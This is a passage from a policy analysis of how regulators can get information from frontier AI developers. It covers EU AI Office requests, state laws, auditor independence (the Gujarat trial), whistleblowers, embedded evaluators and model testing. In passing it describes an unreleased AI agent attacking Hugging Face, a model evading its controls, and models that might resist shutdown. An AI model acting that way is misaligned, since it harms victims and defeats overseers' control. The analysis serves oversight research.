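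Mondaq reports that the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama (2026), a French financial news site, reports more than 30 recipients for the two subjects together. Both counts can be correct if nearly all the recipients were in the copyright group. The Commission did not name the companies, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models.

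The sources also disagree on when the requests were sent. Mondaq gives 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The 24th is more likely, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, so he was in a good position to know when the requests arrived. The 29th was a Saturday, and the later date probably comes from Virkkunen's announcement of the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

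The recipients had to answer the requests, even though the title, according to Mätzler, was "Simple request for information". Some EU procedures use "simple" for requests that companies may leave unanswered, and Mondaq describes such a rule for certain AI systems. Article 91, which governs models, makes no such distinction and provides that the developer "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply, and Stan also reports that refusing a request is a finable offence in itself.

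The title might still help a developer that didn't answer. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent failures, and a developer could say the title led it to think answering was voluntary. That would be a weak defence for a large company with lawyers, especially since Article 91 requires each request to mention the possible fines. But the Commission could remove the argument by changing the title.

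The copyright requests show graduated oversight working in a fairly easy case, because anyone can see that a summary is missing. The AI Office moved to formal requests for companies that had not joined the informal talks. It is less clear what happened to companies that joined the talks but still published nothing. If attending was enough to avoid a formal request, they had a good reason to keep attending without publishing.

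The safety requests were harder to write and will be harder to assess. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. A developer can answer a question about outside evaluations with a list of firms and dates, but the AI Office then has to find out which version of the model each firm tested. Neither set of requests had led to a publicly announced fine when Mondaq's article appeared, and the article describes model evaluations as still to come.

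### Overdue clinical-trial results

The AI Office's requests are too recent to show whether the later steps work, but US rules on reporting clinical trials have a longer record. A 2007 law requires the companies and universities responsible for many trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the last main measurement. The register shows when each trial finished, so finding late results mostly requires comparing dates.

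The FDA enforces the duty in stages. It first sends a preliminary notice giving the sponsor 30 days to submit the results. If they don't arrive, it can send a formal notice of noncompliance. If the results are still missing 30 days later, the law allows a fine of up to $10,000 for each further day, before adjustment for inflation. A sponsor that took another year to report could be fined up to $3.65 million.

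Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre measured compliance in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). Of 4,209 trials with results due by September 2019, 64 percent had reported them, including 41 percent that had reported on time. The other 1,523 had not reported. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and compliance had not improved since mid-2018.

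The FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron Pharma, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. By then it had sent a little over 40 preliminary notices, about 3 percent of the number of unreported trials in the 2020 study. As of 2024, it had not announced any fines.

Reshma Ramachandran, Christopher Morten and Joseph Ross found in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (2021) that most sponsors that received a preliminary notice then submitted their results. This suggests that the lower steps work when the agency uses them. The FDA may have chosen sponsors that were likely to respond, so 1,500 letters might have had a lower success rate, but letters are cheap enough that it would have been worth sending them to find out.

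Anyone with a web browser could see the breaches, so missing information does little to explain this record. Officials could choose whether to send a notice, and they rarely did. The daily penalty could not begin until the FDA had sent a formal notice, so a sponsor that never received one could be years late without paying anything. For a missing training-data summary or safety framework, a law could instead start the daily penalty on the due date, as New York and Illinois do for late disclosure statements. At their rate of $1,000 a day, however, a developer would pay only $365,000 for being a year late.

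### Automatic steps in banking

American banking law tries to keep officials from hesitating by making some steps mandatory. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators kept failing institutions open, hoping they would recover, which often increased the losses. A 1991 law therefore introduced prompt corrective action, which ties the regulator's response to a bank's capital, roughly the value of what it owns minus what it owes.

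A bank whose capital falls below the required ratios must submit a plan to restore it, generally within 45 days, and faces limits on its growth. The restrictions tighten if its capital falls further. Once its tangible equity (a strict measure of capital) falls to 2 percent of its assets or less, the regulator normally has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator, which usually means closing the bank.

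After the financial crisis, GAO reviewed the record of prompt corrective action in *Bank Regulation* (2011). Regulators' use of it had grown tenfold since 2008, but every bank that went through it for lack of capital and then failed caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never been through it. GAO explained that problems with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually appear before its capital falls, so the bank may be beyond rescue by the time the automatic steps begin.

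That comparison covers only banks that failed, so it can't show how many others raised new capital because they feared the automatic steps. Regulators told GAO that the system encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. GAO found that measures such as the quality of a bank's loans helped to predict failure, and it wanted regulators to consider adding an earlier trigger. It did not recommend abandoning the system.

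Silicon Valley Bank shows how far a trigger for intervention can lag behind a firm's actual condition. The bank was still in the highest capital category when it failed in March 2023. At the end of 2022 it reported about $16 billion in equity. That figure left out about $15 billion in losses on bonds, which accounting rules let the bank record at their original cost because it intended to hold them until they matured. Subtracting those losses would have left about $1 billion, or roughly half a percent of its assets, far below the 2 percent that normally leads to closure.

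Silicon Valley Bank had disclosed the losses in its accounts, but the mandatory supervisory steps depended on a different number and came too late. Supervisors had discretion to act earlier and had noticed other weaknesses as well, but they did not use that discretion forcefully enough. According to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed.

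An AI law that steps up oversight only after injuries or $1 billion in damage has a similar lag. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI staff had seen agents on the internet weeks before the attack, but no harm had yet occurred that could trigger an automatic response. A better trigger would be a fact that appears early and that the regulator can check, such as an unanswered request, a missing test of the final model, or a long delay between a monitoring alert and the decision to stop a test. For example, the law could require the regulator to begin an audit if a developer missed a deadline by 30 days.

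Developers would adjust to any fixed trigger. If the trigger were a late reply, they would reply on time but include less in each answer. Automatic steps therefore suit simple duties, where a partial answer is easy to recognise. The regulator still needs discretion to act sooner when the evidence is alarming. The clinical-trial record suggests that the regulator may not use that discretion, so a legislature could also require it to publish its reasons whenever it decides not to take the next step.

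### The missing middle in the state laws

The three state laws provide few steps between the mildest form of oversight and the most severe. If an incident report leaves out how a model escaped, Cal OES can ask, but SB 53 doesn't require the developer to answer. The only further step in that law is a lawsuit by the Attorney General.

The Attorney General can investigate under more general laws, as Bonta did when he subpoenaed OpenAI, but the Attorney General's office enforces the law and looks for violations. An engineer who might willingly explain a failure to a technical agency will probably say less to a prosecutor. The process is also poorly suited to minor problems. To find out why one test log is missing, a state should not have to go through the office that would bring the lawsuit.

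New York and Illinois have slightly more oversight tools. New York's new office can make rules, which may let it define how developers should answer follow-up questions, but it has not yet begun its work. Illinois will require an independent audit every year from 2028. An audit can reveal a weak procedure before anyone decides whether to sue, but it may come many months after an incident.

Without a middle step, the state also can't follow Harrington's approach of inspecting past violators more closely, because it would have no routine power to inspect anyone. A company that paid a $1 million penalty in March could face the same supervision in April as a company with a perfect record.

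### Investigative powers for Cal OES

LawAI proposes to fill this gap in California by letting Cal OES compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, use outside experts to help examine the systems involved, and publish its findings. If a developer reported only that a model had evaded its controls and been contained, the agency could ask for the logs, interview the engineer who saw the first alert, and have an expert test whether the repair worked.

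LawAI would also replace the summaries of internal-use assessments with quarterly risk reports. Large developers would have to cover every category of catastrophic risk and the risks from automated AI research, whether or not they had planned an assessment. If a risk rose substantially above the last reported level, they would have to tell Cal OES within 24 hours. This would give the agency a reason to ask questions before an incident, although developers could sometimes delay by judging that a rise was not yet substantial.

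LawAI considers it necessary to give California purpose-built powers in addition to the investigative powers it already has. The OpenAI case seems to support this view, if Bonta's office is right that the company answered subpoenas mainly with blog posts and redacted correspondence. However, OpenAI could send the same material to Cal OES, so the new power would achieve more only with a firm deadline, a penalty for missing it, and staff who could recognise an inadequate answer.

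A second difficulty, also raised by California's lawsuit, is that a thorough investigation gives the state evidence against the developer. American transport law partly avoids this problem. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents, and its reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though the underlying facts remain available to victims. California could similarly exclude Cal OES's conclusions as evidence without excluding the developer's original logs.

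### California's November recommendations

California's own recommendations, in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, go further than LawAI's in some respects. Governor Newsom presented the report on 18 November, but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency, dates it to 16 November. That was the deadline in his executive order, so the report was probably finished two days before he announced it.

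Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all major developers. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), independent testing would cover training, development and deployment. Licensed organisations would carry out the tests and give the state their unredacted findings. CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lacked independence or technical skill. It also reports that the experts suggested letting officials assign evaluators to developers.

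These findings could give a regulator the evidence it needs to move to the next step. At present, Cal OES would usually have to learn of a weakness from the developer. Under the proposal, an evaluator might tell the state that a model's containment had failed, and officials could demand a repair before anything worse happened. This depends on the evaluator having full access, because it can't report a test the developer never showed it.

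At the highest level of oversight, officials could order a developer to halt a model. According to UA.News, they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. Cal OES would then investigate what went wrong. CalMatters reports that the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a dangerous system itself.

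Developers would also have to demonstrate in advance that they can shut down their models. This requirement is useful because the state can watch a demonstration without interpreting a safety report. Officials could time how long the company takes to stop every running copy and check whether the shutdown included internal test systems. A failed drill would be indisputable evidence of a problem, though passing would not prove that the company could stop a model that was trying to avoid shutdown.

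The evidence requirement for a shutdown order may be hard to meet in time, and a demanding standard can prevent orders that are worth giving. Suppose that halting a model for a week costs a developer $385 million in revenue and would prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. Counting only these sums, the state should give the order if the chance of disaster is above about 4 percent, but few judges would call a 4 percent chance "compelling evidence". A fuller calculation would include customers' losses from the shutdown and any deaths the disaster might cause.

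A demanding standard also has advantages, because a hospital or a bank may rely on the model, and officials who misunderstand a log could do serious damage. A graduated power would reduce this conflict. On weaker evidence, the state could order a developer to pause one test or disconnect a model from the internet for 48 hours while experts examined the logs. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure already favors such orders, but it would help to set a lower standard of evidence for them.

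None of this is law yet. California's legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December 2026. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a safety bill that, according to CalMatters, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, so he has moved much closer to a position he once rejected. Xavier Becerra, who will soon succeed him as governor, supported one part of the new package, funding for public computing, during his campaign.

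### Proposals in Congress

Senators Brian Schatz, Mark Warner and Andy Kim have proposed a bill that would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the federal government before releasing them to the public (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). The bill appears to be the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* attributes to the same three senators.

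Early access would let officials test a model while the developer still had a strong reason to answer their questions quickly. The threat to withhold certification gave Volkswagen such a reason. But a duty to share a model is weaker than a need for approval, because a developer that may release the model anyway can delay its answers. The duty would also not cover a model that the developer never intended to release, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

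Other proposals would allow stronger action at the higher steps. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senate negotiators discussed a sequence much like the EU's. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and could send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If the government then wanted to block a release, the developer could challenge it in federal court.

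Senator Rand Paul objected to broad mandates of this kind when he blocked a different bill, which would have required an emergency shutdown switch in advanced models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes him asking whether doctors would have to build one into prescription software. He wanted a committee to study the risks first. His example is a fair criticism of a vague definition, but a law limited to frontier developers would not apply to a doctor. Further study would also be difficult because developers hold much of the information a committee would need.

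The Schatz-Warner bill had not passed when its sponsors tried to force a Senate vote around the start of October. In November, Senate Democrats were still debating what to do first on AI when they take the majority in January 2027, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. President Trump has said existing powers are adequate, so he might veto whatever they pass. A federal law could also remove some of the steps states already have, because Senate negotiators discussed blocking states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

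## Who besides the developer can supply the missing information?

A regulator that gets an incomplete answer from a developer can try to get the rest from someone else. In the biology example, an engineer may know that nobody tested the final model, and an auditor could find this out by comparing dates in the logs.

| Source | What it can observe | Who controls its access | Legal protection | How it can fail |
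|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Records, staff and models that the developer opens to them | Mostly the developer; Illinois law will set some access rules | Terms of the contract; in Illinois, also the audit rules | They soften findings to keep the client |
| Employees | Their own team's work, including tests that nobody ran | The employer | SB 53 for safety staff; EU law for most workers | They stay silent, or know only a fragment |
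| Business partners | Computing use, or the behaviour of a released model | The developer, through contracts | A right to complain in the EU for firms that build on a model; little for cloud companies | They depend on the developer's business |
| Victims | Damage and traces on their own systems | The victims themselves | They can report to Cal OES or sue | They miss the attack or cannot identify the attacker |

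Victims alone hold records that the developer never controlled, but they have them only once something has gone wrong.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audits check whether the developer complies with its own safety framework, the National Law Review reports. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General receive the full report, and the public gets a redacted summary. The developer must "retain" the auditor, so it chooses the firm and presumably pays it.

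California Governor Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment of AI systems in 2026, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The June version of AB 1405, as summarised by CalMatters, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. Neither bill appears to require frontier developers to hire an auditor, and the state will receive no audit report on a developer that doesn't hire one.

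*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. Suppose the framework promises "appropriate testing" and the developer asks its model ten easy questions about biology. A compliance reviewer might have to pass the developer, while an adequacy reviewer would not have to. Because the Illinois audit checks compliance, it could encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks.

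Homewood and colleagues discuss a method that would reduce this problem. Before the review begins, someone translates the framework into a list of specific controls, and the reviewer checks each one. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have had to decide whether high cyber risk alone triggered the extra safeguards before anyone could write that item on the list. This would have created a dated record of OpenAI's interpretation, which was the evidence missing from the dispute.

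A reviewer's conclusions also depend on what evidence it has seen. For the biology test, an organisation chart would show who was responsible, and internal reports would show what the company planned to do. Interviews with staff might reveal what it did, and the reviewer could check this against the logs and the model itself. The least demanding review that Homewood and colleagues outline uses only the first sort of evidence, such as organisation charts and published documents, so it would probably not detect that a test had never taken place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes standard assurance levels, so that readers know what they must assume to trust an audit's conclusions. Officials in Illinois could ask more simply for a list of every claim the auditor accepted without checking.

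Developers have reason to limit auditors' access, since an auditor can leak what it reads. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. Reading rooms and a log of every file the auditor opens can reduce this risk. Staff may also censor themselves when an auditor is in the room, and these measures do little to prevent that. However, the research Homewood and colleagues cite also found that employees told auditors about problems they had not reported to senior management.

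### The Gujarat trial

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Industrial plants there with a high potential for pollution must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires an auditor, who measures its pollution in three seasons. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator for two years to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

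The sample was all 473 plants in two heavily polluted regions that had to use private audit firms. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for treatment and left the others under the old system. For the treated plants, they made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of the measurements and a modest profit.
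3. An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew that the chance of such a "backcheck" was 20 percent, but the visits came without warning.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended partly on how well its readings matched the backchecks.

Near the end of the trial, the agency also repeated readings at a sample of untreated plants. Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and many of these readings were only just below it. Auditors at treated plants were 80 percent less likely to do this, which implies a rate of about 6 percent. Some auditors worked for both groups of plants and reported more truthfully at the treated ones, so better auditors at the treated plants do not explain the result.

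In a survey about six months after the last audits, the treated plants' average pollution was also lower by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. More truthful audits might not have reduced pollution if the regulator had ignored the reports.

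Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than a proper audit would have cost at most plants. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped measurements. Illinois could check for audits priced too low to be done properly by asking each auditor for its fee and hours worked.

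The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy improved the second year's reports. They caution that the results may not apply in other industries.

### A market with few clients and few auditors

The case for not letting clients choose their auditors is probably stronger in AI than it was in Gujarat. An audit team there could serve up to 15 plants a year, so a team with a full list would lose about 7 percent of its clients if one plant dropped it over an unfavorable report. An AI auditor with two frontier developers as clients would lose half if one of them did the same. If the state collected a fee from every developer and used it to appoint and pay the auditors, an auditor could report a failed test without risking its income.

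Random assignment would be harder because so few auditors are qualified. Suppose four firms can do the work, but one sells other services to the developer and another already audits its closest rival. The state would be choosing between two, and might do better to pick one openly and explain why. California's November recommendations include letting officials assign evaluators to developers, which would bring California closer to the Gujarat design than Illinois will be.

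Backchecks need to work differently too. If there are five audits a year and the state repeats one in five, an auditor could go years without having its work checked. The state could instead recheck a small part of every audit. Suppose an audit report makes 200 factual claims and the auditor has falsified 20 of them. If officials check 20 claims at random, they have about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one false claim.

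Linking auditors' pay to accuracy works only for facts that someone can check again. A technician can remeasure a factory chimney's emissions two weeks later, but a developer may have replaced its model by then, so the law would have to make it keep the version the auditor tested. An auditor's judgment that the tests were adequate can't be checked against a measurement, so the state could not fairly link pay to it. The state would also be unable to spot suspicious patterns across audits. Hundreds of emissions readings just under a legal limit look wrong even to someone who has never visited the plants, but five audit reports on five different frameworks are too few to reveal such a pattern.

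### Employees

Employees can report things that no document records, such as a manager's decision to cancel a test. This makes them the best source when a developer has chosen not to look for a problem. But they also have the most to lose by reporting, and the employer decides which files they can open.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", defined as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The definition excludes contractors and, on its face, engineers who train models but have no safety duties, even if they see the test results. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. It is therefore less useful to an employee reporting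 a danger that breaks no law than to one reporting that a developer violated its own safety framework.

The statute also protects a covered employee's reports only if they go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list Cal OES or outside evaluators.

This last gap became relevant in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. An outsider cannot tell who is right without seeing what the two shared, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to evaluators. If so, evaluators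 would receive less information, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

Large developers must also give their staff an anonymous internal channel. OpenAI has run one since April 2024 and states that employees have the right to report to government agencies, including California's Attorney General. Reports on the internal channel go to the company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams. This can get a problem fixed, but the regulator learns of it only if the company or the employee reports it outside the company. In one review of published policies, AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public commitment by a frontier developer. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published a policy at that point.

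In the EU, an employee can go straight to the regulator. The AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as current employees, including many whom SB 53 leaves out. However, member states enforce it through their own laws, and most frontier developers employ most of their staff in the United States. A researcher fired in San Francisco would probably get little help from a court in Dublin, so the tool's anonymity matters more to her than the directive.

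American vehicle-safety law offers people payment for information, which neither SB 53 nor the EU does. Since 2015, employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships have been able to receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. NHTSA made its first award in 2021, paying more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was slow to recall cars with faulty engines.

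A programme of this kind would need larger fines than state laws now allow. California's maximum of $1 million for one violation would not exceed the threshold in the vehicle programme. Without the threshold, the largest reward would be $300,000, which may be less than a senior researcher would lose in shares by being dismissed. If the EU fined a company with a turnover of $20 billion the maximum of $600 million, the same percentages would give a reward of between $60 million and $180 million. With rewards that large, an employee might let a violation grow before reporting it. The vehicle law partly guards against this by generally requiring staff to use the company's internal channel first, but that also warns a dishonest company.

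### Business partners

A cloud company that rents chips to a developer can help establish whether a model falls under the law at all, which nobody else outside the developer can do. If a developer rents 30,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would take about 96 days to reach the state threshold of 10^26 operations. A regulator who saw a bill for that many chips over three months would have good reason to ask what the developer was training.

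The cloud company's bill would not establish how much computing the developer used for training, because the developer could have used the same chips to answer customers' questions, or split its training among several cloud companies and its own data centres. The cloud company may also be reluctant to help. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, so each would be giving evidence against a large customer in which it has invested. None of the four AI laws requires cloud companies to report such use. A state would have to subpoena the records under its general powers, which it could do only if it already suspected a violation.

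Firms that build products on a model see much more of how it behaves. They may notice that it has become worse at refusing dangerous requests since the last update, or that it takes actions nobody asked for. But they see only released models with the usual safeguards on, so they could not repeat the biology test from the opening example, which requires a version with its refusals switched off.

Firms that build products on a developer's model have a stronger legal position in Europe than in the United States. The AI Act requires developers to give them documentation on what the model can and cannot do. It also lets them complain about a suspected breach to the AI Office, which can compare the documentation with what the developer has told it. In the United States, these firms depend mainly on what they can negotiate. The National Law Review advises corporate buyers to ask for audit summaries,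 transparency reports and prompt notice of incidents in their contracts. A large bank might get such terms, but a small company that accepts standard terms online would not. Even the bank may hesitate to pass what it learns to a regulator if its product depends on the model.

### Victims

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. Regulators can therefore use a victim's records both to establish that an incident happened and to date it independently of the developer. If a victim's logs show an intrusion on 11 July and the developer claims to have discovered it on 20 July, officials can ask what the developer's monitoring recorded in between.

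SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, so a victim does not have to wait for the developer to report it. But public reports are subject to the same definition of a critical safety incident as developer reports, and the attack on Hugging Face did not meet it. Victims can also sue under general law, but the Illinois Act gives them no right to sue for breaches of the Act itself.

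Most victims are less well equipped than Hugging Face. RubyGems noticed the attack on its library at once but apparently did not learn for four months that the agents were OpenAI's, and a hospital or a school might never notice an attack. Some victims will also prefer not to report an intrusion, because doing so means admitting to customers that their security failed. A developer could offer them compensation in return for confidentiality, which might satisfy both sides but leave the regulator uninformed. Some failures, such as a missing biology test, have no victim yet.

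### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Such evaluators could see failures that have no victim, and they might hear from employees who would never call a government hotline.

The talks that followed were largely about publication. As late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

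Ten days later Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to METR, the non-profit evaluator that had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. Two of these are Apollo Research and Transluce, non-profit or research groups that study how models deceive and misbehave. The terms differ considerably:

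| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods; only employees whom OpenAI authorises | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
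| Publication | No veto; narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls the text, subject to redactions, but may publish nothing about internal-only models |

The terms for METR come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and those for Apollo from its own statements and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the arrangements do not meet Altman's pledge. On the published terms, he is right. Apollo can speak only to people OpenAI has cleared,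 whereas an employee can simply ask a colleague what happened. Apollo can publish what those people say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may tell the public when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

Transluce is not allowed to publish its results about internal-only models, so the public will see only its findings about released ones. This is a serious gap, since an unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings and could act on them.

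Anthropic's arrangement is stronger, but its first result shows how much the remaining limits matter. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but a method that makes AI research faster is both a trade secret and the risk METR was there to assess, so protecting the secret also hides evidence about the risk. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

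METR did at least tell readers what kind of evidence was missing, and it had seen far more than for an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report. For that review, METR worked from a version of the report that included five passages the public could not read, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

Some of the other evaluators have closer commercial ties to the companies. More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The main audience for Goodfire,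 the fourth organisation at OpenAI, is the company's own researchers. Goodfire's work may make models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit.

Refusing payment, as Transluce has done for its pilot, removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. In Gujarat, a plant could drop an auditor it disliked and hire another. A developer can similarly drop an unpaid evaluator by declining to renew its access, and an organisation that studies frontier models can hardly do its work without that access. None of the arrangements includes the changes that Duflo and colleagues tested, since the developers choose their evaluators and no outside body repeats a sample of the work.

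Anthropic has compared its scheme to placing permanent examiners inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The access is similar, but bank examiners work for the regulator and report to it, and a bank cannot redact what they tell it. METR, Apollo and Transluce have no announced duty to report to the AI Office, Cal OES or any other authority. A regulator that wants their findings can read what they publish, like anyone else.

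The AI Office could still learn more from METR's report than an ordinary reader, because it can request the evidence METR left out. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which the AI Office could use to decide what to request from Anthropic. The Commission must protect any trade secrets it obtains through a request for information, so the risk of helping a competitor is a weaker reason to refuse. Cal OES cannot make such requests, but California could give it the same evidence by requiring evaluators to send it their unredacted reports, as Illinois will require for audits. Developers might then give less access to evaluators they admit voluntarily, so the requirement would work best alongside a legal duty to give evaluators access.

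## Can the regulator test models itself, including those used only inside the company?

A regulator that doubts a developer's biology results can repeat the tests. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. None of the three state laws gives an agency that power.

A repeat test shows what the model can do today, but not whether the developer tested it before release, as its safety framework promised. Under SB 53, a large developer that skips a promised test breaks the law even if its model turns out to be harmless, and a large developer with a dangerous model may have complied if it ran every test it promised. The regulator therefore also needs to see the developer's own results. If the developer reported that its model answered 10 percent of the hard biology questions correctly and the regulator gets 60 percent,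 the regulator can investigate the difference.

### What an evaluation needs

The regulator has to test the same model that the developer assessed or released. A developer could prove that the model is the same with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that holds the model's weights. Changing a single weight changes the code, so an inspector could compare the code from the day of the developer's test with the code of the file now used to serve customers. The developer would have to explain any mismatch, but a mismatch would not prove that the model had become more dangerous. Companies often round the weights to make a model cheaper to run, which also changes the code.

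The tools and safeguards around the model also affect test results. A model that can search the internet and run programs for hours can do more than the same model in a chat window, while filters outside the model may block dangerous requests. The regulator should test without the filters to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights, and with them to learn what a customer could do.

Computing resources matter because a rare success may appear only after many attempts. If a model solves a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts, ten attempts have a 40 percent chance of revealing the ability, and 100 attempts have a 99 percent chance. Testing 200 such tasks 100 times each takes 20,000 attempts. At $5 an attempt, this costs $100,000, which a government can afford. But if the developer allowed only one attempt a minute, the test would take two weeks.

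The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request every level of access that the developer's employees have, including access to source code, the weights and the computers that host the model. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity when it requests access. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

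The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, because a developer that saw the test questions could train its next model to do well on them without making it any safer. But then nobody could use the developer's logs to settle a later dispute about how the evaluators ran the test, so the Commission has to keep good records of its own.

### Queries, weights and records

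| Type of access | What a regulator can learn | What it still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
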